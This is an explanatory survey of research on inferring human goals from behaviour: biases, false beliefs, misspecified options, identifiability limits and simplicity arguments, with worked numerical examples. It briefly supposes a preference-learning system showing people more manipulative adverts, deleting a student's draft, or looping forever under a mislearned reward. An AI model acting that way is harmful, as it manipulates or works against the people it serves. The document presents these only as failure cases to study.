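*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, as people often do. But a system that assumes noisy rationality treats every error as a random slip, so it has no reason to prefer that explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

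A system that knows about a common error can correct for it, but a wrong guess about the error may be worse than no guess. If the system assumes the student puts short-term pleasures first, it may conclude that they enjoy writing through the night. Shah and colleagues add that nobody would want it to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

### Temptation and false beliefs

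One approach is to include the person's errors in the system's model of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that leads people to abandon their own plans. A person in their model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is one day, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 55, so they take the $100.

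In the main example, Alice is looking for lunch and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but she stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to her starting point. Suppose the café is worth 7 to her, and a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later. The café is six steps away, and the two doughnut shops are three and four steps away. At the start, the café is worth 1.0 to her and the shops 0.9 and 0.67, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the farther shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 2.3.

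Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Her counterpart Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

The system infers preferences by applying Bayes' rule jointly to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise. From Alice's walk, it concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and prefers the café. If she is naive, she can't value the café too much more than the doughnuts, or she would have resisted them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route has closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she was heading there and didn't know it had closed.

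Evans and colleagues tested the model against people's judgements of the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated four explanations. They rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In another experiment, people saw no such evidence and wrote their own explanations. The three most plausible explanations were the same for the model and for people, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

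A third experiment showed someone eating at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but 27 out of 50 is consistent with an even split. The walkers were also imaginary, so agreement with human judges shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

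### Wrong beliefs about a machine

Someone who steers an unfamiliar machine badly may be steering sensibly given what they believe each control does. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer those beliefs.

Their method first observes the user on tasks with known goals and finds a set of beliefs under which the user's actions would have been nearly optimal. On a new task, it infers where the user expected a button press to lead and performs the action that actually leads there. It can also use the inferred beliefs in inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward.

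A single training task isn't enough to identify the user's beliefs, because a belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain anything the user did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several targets and sometimes also assume that the user's beliefs don't differ too much from reality.

They tested the method on simulated users who were moving around a small grid and had mixed up the four direction keys. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the users knew the keys, failed to learn their rewards. It learned the rewards accurately when it used the inferred beliefs instead. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than using beliefs inferred beforehand, so knowing the goals of the training tasks was important.

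Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. When it translated their key presses based on that inference, they landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant.

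The assistance helped players, but this is weaker evidence about what they believed. Players with slow reactions might also act as though the game were slower. The assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could make landing easier whatever the player believes about gravity. The study did not compare it with assistance that only slowed things down.

Reddy and colleagues also assume that the user's beliefs stay fixed, although people who keep crashing tend to revise them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead considers two models of a person who is still improving. In one, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, their behaviour settles into noisy rationality. The paper proves that some methods of inferring the reward work in these settings and that others cannot be guaranteed to work.

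### Instructions based on false expectations

People's false beliefs about a machine affect the instructions they give it as well as their actions. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea and describes how to make it: fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves, then brew them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot considers only the request for tea, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

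The robot can instead simulate the user's plan in a model of what the user believes it can do. At the end of that simulation there is tea made with good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. The user's goal must be somewhere in this final state, though it may not include all of it. To decide which facts to ask about first, the robot estimates how likely each one is to be part of the goal:

P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that includes the fact|)

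It calculates both costs in the user's version of the world. Suppose the user's plan costs 6 and making tea with any leaves costs 3. Making tea with good leaves costs at least 6, so good leaves get a weight of 1. At β = 1, a fact true of any cup of tea, such as the kettle being hot, gets a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05, because wanting it wouldn't explain why the user would bother with the ladder. Using the ladder also gets a weight of 1, since the user thinks good leaves require it. The robot therefore has to ask whether the ladder matters.

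A general question such as "Is tea all you want?" would probably fail. People leave things out partly because they can't imagine them being otherwise. For example, nobody specifies that tea should contain water. The robot instead asks about one fact at a time. In the tea example, it needed an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them it asked no questions, because the robot could produce everything in the expected final state and did so. This safely satisfies the user but may involve a lot of work on things they don't care about. On the block-stacking problems, the method saved very few questions, and one planetary rover problem needed 29 questions on average.

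*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions. The user wants the robot to reach some states and avoid others, and writes a reward that would produce this behaviour if the robot worked as they think it does. The system therefore works out every optimal policy for that reward in the task as the user imagines it. The user can't object to a state that any of these policies visits, or they would have written a different reward, and all of the policies must visit any state the user requires.

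This leaves one list of states the user might forbid and another of states they might require. The system looks for a policy that works on the real robot, avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. When no such policy exists, it asks the user about the states causing the conflict.

On grid tasks with up to 144 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. The simplified version didn't calculate a posterior and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison is probably better evidence about the value of asking than about inverse reward design. In both papers, the system is told in advance what the user wrongly believes, and a program with access to the true goal answers its questions.

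Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue that there may be no true reward function, meaning one that works both in the user's imagination and in reality. In their example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe end and the other to an unsafe one, and the user has confused them. A reward for pressing the switch the user thinks is safe sends the robot to the unsafe end, but a reward for pressing the other switch would look wrong to the user.

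But the example works only if the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. A reward for arriving at the safe end would look right to the user and would also make the real robot press the correct switch. The paper's formal definition rules out such a reward, because it attaches rewards to actions and the robot takes no action once it has arrived. In their experiments, however, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states. The example therefore supports rewarding outcomes instead of steps more than it supports giving up on true rewards.

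### Learning the errors from data

All these methods require someone to know which errors to look for, what the user believes, or the goals of some earlier tasks. Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could instead learn how a person plans, whatever their biases.

One approach uses a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts the person's behaviour. The system first trains the network to imitate the person's planning. It can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did.

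Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's biases from their goals, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version of their method was also given the true reward in some tasks. The other was given no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it started with a network trained on optimal behaviour and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Without that starting point, the second version earned only 2.6% of the available reward on average. The system couldn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its opposite, because both behave in exactly the same way.

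The tests used 12 kinds of simulated person on random 14-by-14 grids. Six planned without random errors: one optimal, one short-sighted, one that gave in to temptation, one that avoided it, one overconfident about where a move would take it, and one underconfident about this. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward a robot earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

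| How the system models the person | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using the network | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Noisily rational, using the network | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learned, with no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Near-optimal, using an exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% |

For people who made no random errors, learning the biases was no better than assuming they acted optimally. Shah and colleagues suggest that these simulated people usually ended up at the best location despite their biases, and that knowing this location is enough to earn most of the reward. For people who did make random errors, learning the biases helped by about 8 points when the system knew some rewards and by only 1 point when it didn't. The version without known rewards was useful mainly because it came close to the better of the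 two fixed assumptions in both columns, so nobody had to choose between them in advance.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was "dwarfed" by the loss in performance from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned versions about 87%. However, the exact planner earned only 8.7% with the noisy version of the same demonstrator. Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, it earned 71.9%, compared with 89.5% for the learned planner with known rewards. The loss from using a network was a serious problem in 2019, but the results don't support returning to an exact planner unless its assumptions about noise are also right.

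The simulated people also had the same bias in every task, while a real person may be impatient about food and cautious about money. The system learned from 8,000 demonstrations, far more than most people would give a household robot.

### Being wrong about the options

A system can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

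More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.50 probability that the shopper values the flashy packet 2 points more than the plain one, and a 0.50 probability that the shopper values it 2 points less. With β at 1, one purchase raises the first probability to 0.88, and five purchases raise it above 0.9999. But if the shopper never sees the plain packet, the five purchases contain no information about this preference.

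Freedman and colleagues simulated people on grids containing lava. The person chose the best demonstration from one set of options, while the robot assumed a different set. They measured regret, which here means the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Options the robot assumes | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Average regret | Usual effect on the robot |
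|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person had | Yes | 0.04 | Too confident |
| More than the person had | Yes | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | Too confident |
| More than the person had | No | 0.23 | Not confident enough |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot's model of the person's options leaves out the worse route and wrongly includes several short routes without lava. Under that model, the person picked the worst option, so the robot infers that they prefer long routes through lava.

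The average of 2.06 comes from 24 cases, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the total. The median regret was zero in every row, so such errors were usually harmless in these simulations, though they occasionally led to very large regret.

The almost perfect symmetry of the first two rows follows from a theorem. Let R(C, c) be the true reward that the robot earns after seeing the person choose c and assuming that their options were C. If the person's real options are H and the robot assumes A, the regret is

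Regret(H, A) = R(H, c) − R(A, c)

Suppose that H and A come from a symmetric distribution, so that any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, and that the person would choose the same c from every set that could come up. Then the expected regret is zero, because swapping H and A reverses the sign of the regret and both orders are equally likely.

The theorem shows that errors about the options cancel out on average when the robot is as likely to assume too few options as too many, not that these errors don't matter. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot makes its inference. Real errors are seldom so balanced, since people overlook options far more often than they think of options that don't exist.

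Freedman and colleagues also tested a one-sided error of this sort. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and instead demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the better route, and its regret was 0.67.

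They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming the person had too many options. The robot is then less likely to leave out something the person could have done, which makes the disastrous case in the table's last row less likely. However, the robot assumed too many options in both the peanut shopper and goal-seeking walker examples.

### Acting or teaching

A demonstration is more informative if the person is trying to teach. Someone carrying a tray across a room may stay well away from a rug without thinking about it, but someone who wants to teach a robot to protect the rug would probably make an exaggerated detour around it.

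In a 2019 paper that Freedman and colleagues list among the work on wrong human models, Milli and Dragan studied what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching or simply acting. To see how much this matters, suppose a person is equally likely to want to protect the rug or not to care about it. A person who wants to protect the rug makes the detour 10% of the time when simply acting and 90% when teaching. A person who doesn't care makes it 5% of the time either way.

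| What the robot sees | Probability that the rug matters, if it assumes acting | Probability that the rug matters, if it assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The detour | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| The ordinary route | 0.49 | 0.10 |

If the person is teaching but the robot assumes they are simply acting, it learns less from the detour than it could have. The opposite mistake leads it to treat the ordinary route as strong evidence that the rug doesn't matter. At least with these numbers, assuming that the person is simply acting is safer when damage to the rug would be serious. Inverse reward design runs a similar risk when it treats a missing penalty for lava as permission to cross it.

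### How far a small error spreads

A model of a person may predict their behaviour very accurately and still lead a system to infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone with a nut allergy orders meals through an app. They value a dish without nuts 10 points more than one with nuts, and rice 1 point more than noodles. In 1% of orders they are distracted and tap at random. The app's model assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and does not account for the random taps.

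If the person picks the better dish with probability p, the app infers that the difference in value is

difference = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

The random taps barely affect the estimate for rice, which comes out at 0.99. But they raise the share of orders with nuts from about 0.005% to 0.5%, so the app infers that avoiding nuts is worth 5.3 points instead of 10. Its estimate of the person's strongest preference is wrong by almost half, even though its predictions about nuts are off by only half a percentage point. The app would recommend a dish with nuts if the dish scored 6 points higher in other ways.

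The damage is limited when choices are less one-sided. If the probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, an error of ε in them changes the inferred difference by at most ε / (β × δ × (1 − δ)). With δ at 0.1, the same half a percentage point could shift the estimate by no more than 0.06. This bound becomes useless as δ approaches zero, as it must to cover the things people almost never choose, including those they most want to avoid. Skalse and Abate have worked on a general theory of such errors for inverse reinforcement learning.

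Adding random taps to the app's human model would help, but it wouldn't recover the 10 points in practice. With the taps included, a preference of 7 points predicts that 0.59% of orders contain nuts, and one of 10 points predicts 0.50%. It would take tens of thousands of orders to tell these apart. The app would infer that the preference is strong but not how strong, which is all the evidence supports.

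### Detailed models or forgiving ones

Researchers disagree about how detailed a human model should be. The argument for detail is that a person's biases can reveal more about what they want than rational behaviour would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), there are two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and a system that knows about the optimism can infer the preference. Alice's walk is similar, because she would not have revealed that doughnuts tempt her if she had perfect self-control.

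A wrong model of a person can mislead a system badly, as with the student whose all-night writing looks like a pleasure. The usual advice is therefore to prefer simple models, but the results from Shah and colleagues suggest that allowing for mistakes matters more than simplicity. Assuming optimality is about as simple as a human model can be, and a system that did so earned as little as 7% of the available reward with one simulated person. Systems that assumed noisy rationality, which is almost as simple but allows for mistakes whatever their cause, never earned less than 70%. Those that used a planner learned from known rewards, a much more detailed model, never earned less than 79%.

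A model of a person can also be both detailed and tolerant of error. Evans and colleagues model temptation in detail but also give some probability to noise and false beliefs, so one odd lunch choice doesn't commit the system to a single explanation. This works only if the explanations the system considers include a reasonable one. If its model doesn't include dieting as a possible reason, the system may have to choose between several wrong explanations of why Beth takes the longer route.

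Most of this evidence comes from simulated people whose errors the researchers wrote themselves. Among these studies, only the 12 Lunar Lander players were real people whose goals a system tried to serve. Language models might simulate a wider variety of people. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, used a language model as the user because experiments with people would have been too expensive. The model was given the user's true goals and answered questions about them. A real user who misunderstands the system may not know which of their goals are in doubt, and may misunderstand the questions too. A simulated user could also share the tested system's assumptions about how people behave, particularly if both learned from similar text. The test would then miss the errors that matter most.

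## How much can any amount of behaviour settle?

More data can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour. The app in the nut-allergy example would need tens of thousands of orders to tell a strong preference from a very strong one, but some questions would stay open after any number of orders. A goal is identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would single it out. Goals usually aren't identifiable, even when the system's model of the person is exactly right, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the system also doesn't know how competent the person is, the evidence can fit a goal and its exact opposite equally well.

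### Different rewards, same behaviour

The crudest case is a constant reward, such as zero, which passes Ng and Russell's test because it makes every action optimal. Assuming noisy rationality rules out this case, because a person with a constant reward would choose at random, and most people clearly don't. It doesn't rule out changes to a reward made by potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that these changes leave the best behaviour as it was.

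Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, which is the state's potential. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The person gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so over a whole trajectory these potentials all cancel except that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

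Suppose someone can go to work either by taking a bus to a café first or by walking to a park first. The discount factor is 0.9. Giving the café a potential of 10, and everywhere else a potential of zero, turns the first reward in the table into the second.

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bus to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Café to work | 20 | 10 |
| Walk to the park | 1 | 1 |
| Park to work | 20 | 20 |
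| Whole trip by bus, discounted | 18 | 18 |
| Whole trip on foot, discounted | 19 | 19 |

With β at 1, the person walks 73% of the time under either reward, so observing any number of mornings would not show which reward is right. The first reward describes somebody who slightly enjoys the walk, and the second describes somebody who loves catching the bus.

Designers can use shaping to add intermediate rewards that guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. A system that sees only the behaviour therefore can't separate these added rewards from the goal.

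Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much of a reward stays unknown even when the person's behaviour is known perfectly. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of n × k numbers. Behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so one number per state remains free. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 independent numbers for 40 unknowns. This assumes that the system knows β. If it doesn't, halving every reward and doubling β fits the behaviour just as well.

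*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the problem lies in the model itself, so a better estimator cannot avoid it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined in states the person never reaches.

Fixing the reward of a reference action at zero in every state forces a unique answer, but this is a convention and can give odd results. If walking is the reference action at home and travelling on to work is the reference action elsewhere, taking the bus gets a reward of −1 and everything else gets zero. These rewards predict the person's choices perfectly but assign no value to getting to work, which is presumably the reason for the trip.

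### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited evidence of each kind leaves undetermined about the reward in a fixed environment, instead of adding assumptions until one reward remains. The table gives the main results. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory and can be as short as one step.

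| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The full set of optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping, the split of reward between an action's possible results, and rewards for steps the person can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for steps the person can't reach |
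| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except how steps rank against one another and against zero |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than one who doesn't. If someone picks the better of two fragments of behaviour 99% of the time, the gap in value between them is probably large, and if they pick it 55% of the time, the gap is probably small. A person who never errs reveals only which fragment is better. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that inferring the size of the gap depends heavily on the noise in people's choices having exactly the assumed form.

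*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still improving. If a system assumes only that a person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can generally learn which action they prefer in each state but nothing about how the other actions compare. Assuming that the person is noisily rational restores a guarantee, which depends on how often they visit each state.

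These ambiguities don't matter when every reward that fits the evidence gives the same result in the intended use. For example, a system that needs only an optimal policy for the same environment can ignore shaping. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough for this purpose, but error-free comparisons aren't when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a traveller ranks a window seat above an aisle seat and an aisle seat above a middle seat. The seats could be worth 10, 8 and 0, or 10, 2 and 0, since both fit that ranking. A guaranteed aisle seat is better than an even chance of the other two in the first case, but worse in the second.

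Behaviour settles less about what someone would want in a new environment. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability, and somebody's behaviour shows that pressing the button is worth 5 to them. They might value each drink at 5, or tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or the reverse. If a new machine always gives tea, the button could be worth anything from 0 to 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, the inferred reward could give that action any value at all. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action.

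### Watching the same goal in several settings

A change of environment can also help, provided the system observes the person before and after it. Suppose the bus company reroutes the bus to the park. If the 9 points in the second reward come from catching the bus, wherever it goes, the bus trip is now worth 27 and the walk 19, so the person would almost always take the bus. Under the first reward, the bus trip is still worth 18, and the person would still walk 73% of the time. Seeing the person walk even once after the change would therefore almost rule out the second reward.

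But a third reward fits both routes. It adds 9 points to the bus and to the walk, and takes 10 off each onward trip. The totals are 18 and 19 again, before and after the change. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this kind of failure. Behaviour in two environments can't identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the results identical.

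Cao and colleagues prove that when the only such potentials are trivial, two environments determine the reward up to a constant added to every step, which has no effect on behaviour. The environments can differ in what actions lead to or in how heavily the person discounts the future. A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment, because people act differently as it approaches even if they want the same things. In a world without chance, where the person can wait at the starting point and reach every state within d moves, observing their policy over d + 1 steps is enough, provided the system knows what the final state is worth.

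*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that observing one person in an environment that changes over time would reveal as much about the reward as observing two people in different environments. It may not be necessary to narrow the possibilities to a single reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that an inferred reward works in other environments, even when several rewards still fit the observed behaviour.

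In practice, the environments have to differ substantially, or small errors in estimating the person's behaviour will become large errors in the inferred reward. The person must also want the same thing in each environment. Someone who walks to work in June and takes the bus in December may be showing how they trade comfort against exercise, or may just care less about exercise in winter.

### When competence is also unknown

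Everything so far assumes that the system knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a repeated game, the same action can have different values under different assumptions about planning or the other player, even if preferences stay fixed. A system that doesn't know how someone plans therefore has to infer both their planning and their preferences from the same evidence.

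Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour.

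In the earlier choice between left and right, a person who valued left at 2 and right at 0 picked left with probability 0.88 when β was 1. If β is negative, the person tends to pick the worse option. With β at −1, a person who values left at −2 and right at 0 also picks left with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88.

| Explanation | β | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of left | What would help |
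|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to go left and usually manages it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | Taking them left |
| Wants to go right and usually gets it wrong | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | Taking them right |
| Has no goal, only a habit | none | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | Nothing |

Watching the person in more environments wouldn't separate the first two explanations. Reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out, so someone who always picks the worst action for the opposite goal behaves the same in every environment as someone who always picks the best action for the original one. Shah and colleagues had this problem when their system had neither known rewards nor an initial assumption that people are nearly optimal.

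Compromising between the rewards that fit the behaviour doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the system follows, at least one of those rewards would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the bizarre idea that people always do the opposite of what they want. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward.

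Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour are enough to compute that behaviour, so their description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are almost as short as that, because a few extra instructions can build them from the behaviour. In one, the person has no goal and simply acts this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational, wants to do exactly what they do, and gets a point each time they do it. In a talk, Stuart Armstrong summed up the second type as "humans are fully rational".

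Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation also gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour. The reversal takes only a few more instructions, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. If it took five extra bits, and the prior halved for each bit, the reversed explanation would start out 32 times less likely than the sensible one. But that preference would come from the programming language, and no behaviour could strengthen it.

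The last step is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large those errors are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible.

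The weakest step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the claim that absurd explanations of behaviour are simpler than the sensible one. Behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to describe it. Simplicity would then rule out the absurd explanations built from the behaviour, but not the mirror image of the sensible one, in which the person wants the opposite and acts to get as little of it as possible. Adding requirements to the simplicity rule doesn't work well either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the extreme cases, but one could still say that a person has no goal in half of all situations and wants exactly what they do in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that taking a program's running time into account makes no difference.

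### Which part is the mistake?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2015 about what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, a system with unlimited computing power has a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even though the system can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

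Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate them. Doing better than the person requires distinguishing the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair". A table of someone's behaviour might record that they eat a doughnut whenever they pass the shop, but not whether this is a mistake. He adds that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's goal.

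The distinction matters even more when a system can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advert. If people see the advert and then buy the product, this could mean that they like the product or that the advert made them act against their preferences. A system that assumed the first would have reason to show more adverts.

Choices that look noisy may not be errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person looks only partly rational when forced to choose between options they can't rank.

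### Shared assumptions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people infer one another's goals all the time, even from actions that fail. This is a good reason to think the problem is solvable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system needs these assumptions too, and can't get them from behaviour alone.

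In simple cases, weak assumptions narrow the possible explanations considerably. Assuming that β is positive rules out the explanation that the person wants to go right and keeps failing. Assuming that people usually act for a reason makes pure habit a less likely explanation. Neither assumption is controversial, and a system trained on human judgements about other people would probably learn both.

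Assumptions about particular errors are harder to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of choices between gambles in which people disagreed about the rational answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with context when training on human feedback, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. Someone still has to decide whether, for example, a preference for confident answers is a bias or a taste.

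### Words, regrets and brains

People can say what they want, or say they regret what they did. These statements are often the best evidence available, but Christiano's table includes everything the person would say, so his argument applies to speech too. Such statements help because we assume that what people say about their goals is mostly true.

Suppose the person in the left-or-right example says, "I wanted to go left." The system starts with equal probabilities for a competent person who wants left and an incompetent one who wants right. If people report their goals correctly 95% of the time, the statement raises the probability that the person wants left to 0.95. But if the incompetent person is as bad at reporting goals as at pursuing them, they would say the same thing just as often, and the probability stays at 0.50. The statement doesn't rule out this second possibility, though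 few people would take it seriously, and they would be right not to. Self-reports also have ordinary faults. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

Examining a person's internal reasoning might separate explanations that behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player called Alice holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting as though he has that pair, but Alice stays in. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her choice. She may want to win money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

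If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that, and brains have no such labels. Physiological signals such as a racing heart can be useful evidence, but they have the same limitation, because someone has to interpret them as signs of wanting, fearing or regretting something.

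### A good enough goal

A system may not need to infer the exact goal. If it will act in the same environment, any reward that differs from the true one only by shaping works just as well. Where exact recovery is impossible, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead looks for a reward that approximately preserves how a player responds to others. It finds that even this can be impossible when the system observes only one fixed pair of strategies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines which actions an AI system might take when its behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, without trying to identify that model completely.

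A learned reward can be close to the true one and still lead to terrible behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. A single number for each outcome can record that she values both, but not that she values the vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even slightly confusing means with ends in a learned reward can cause severe misalignment.

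In the trip to work, for example, shaping added 9 points for taking the bus to the café but subtracted 10 when the person left for work. Suppose a system instead learns a reward that gives 9 points for reaching the café and subtracts nothing for leaving. Going to work through the café is then worth 27 points. If going home loses no points, shuttling between home and the café forever is worth about 47, so a robot that maximised this reward would never get to work.

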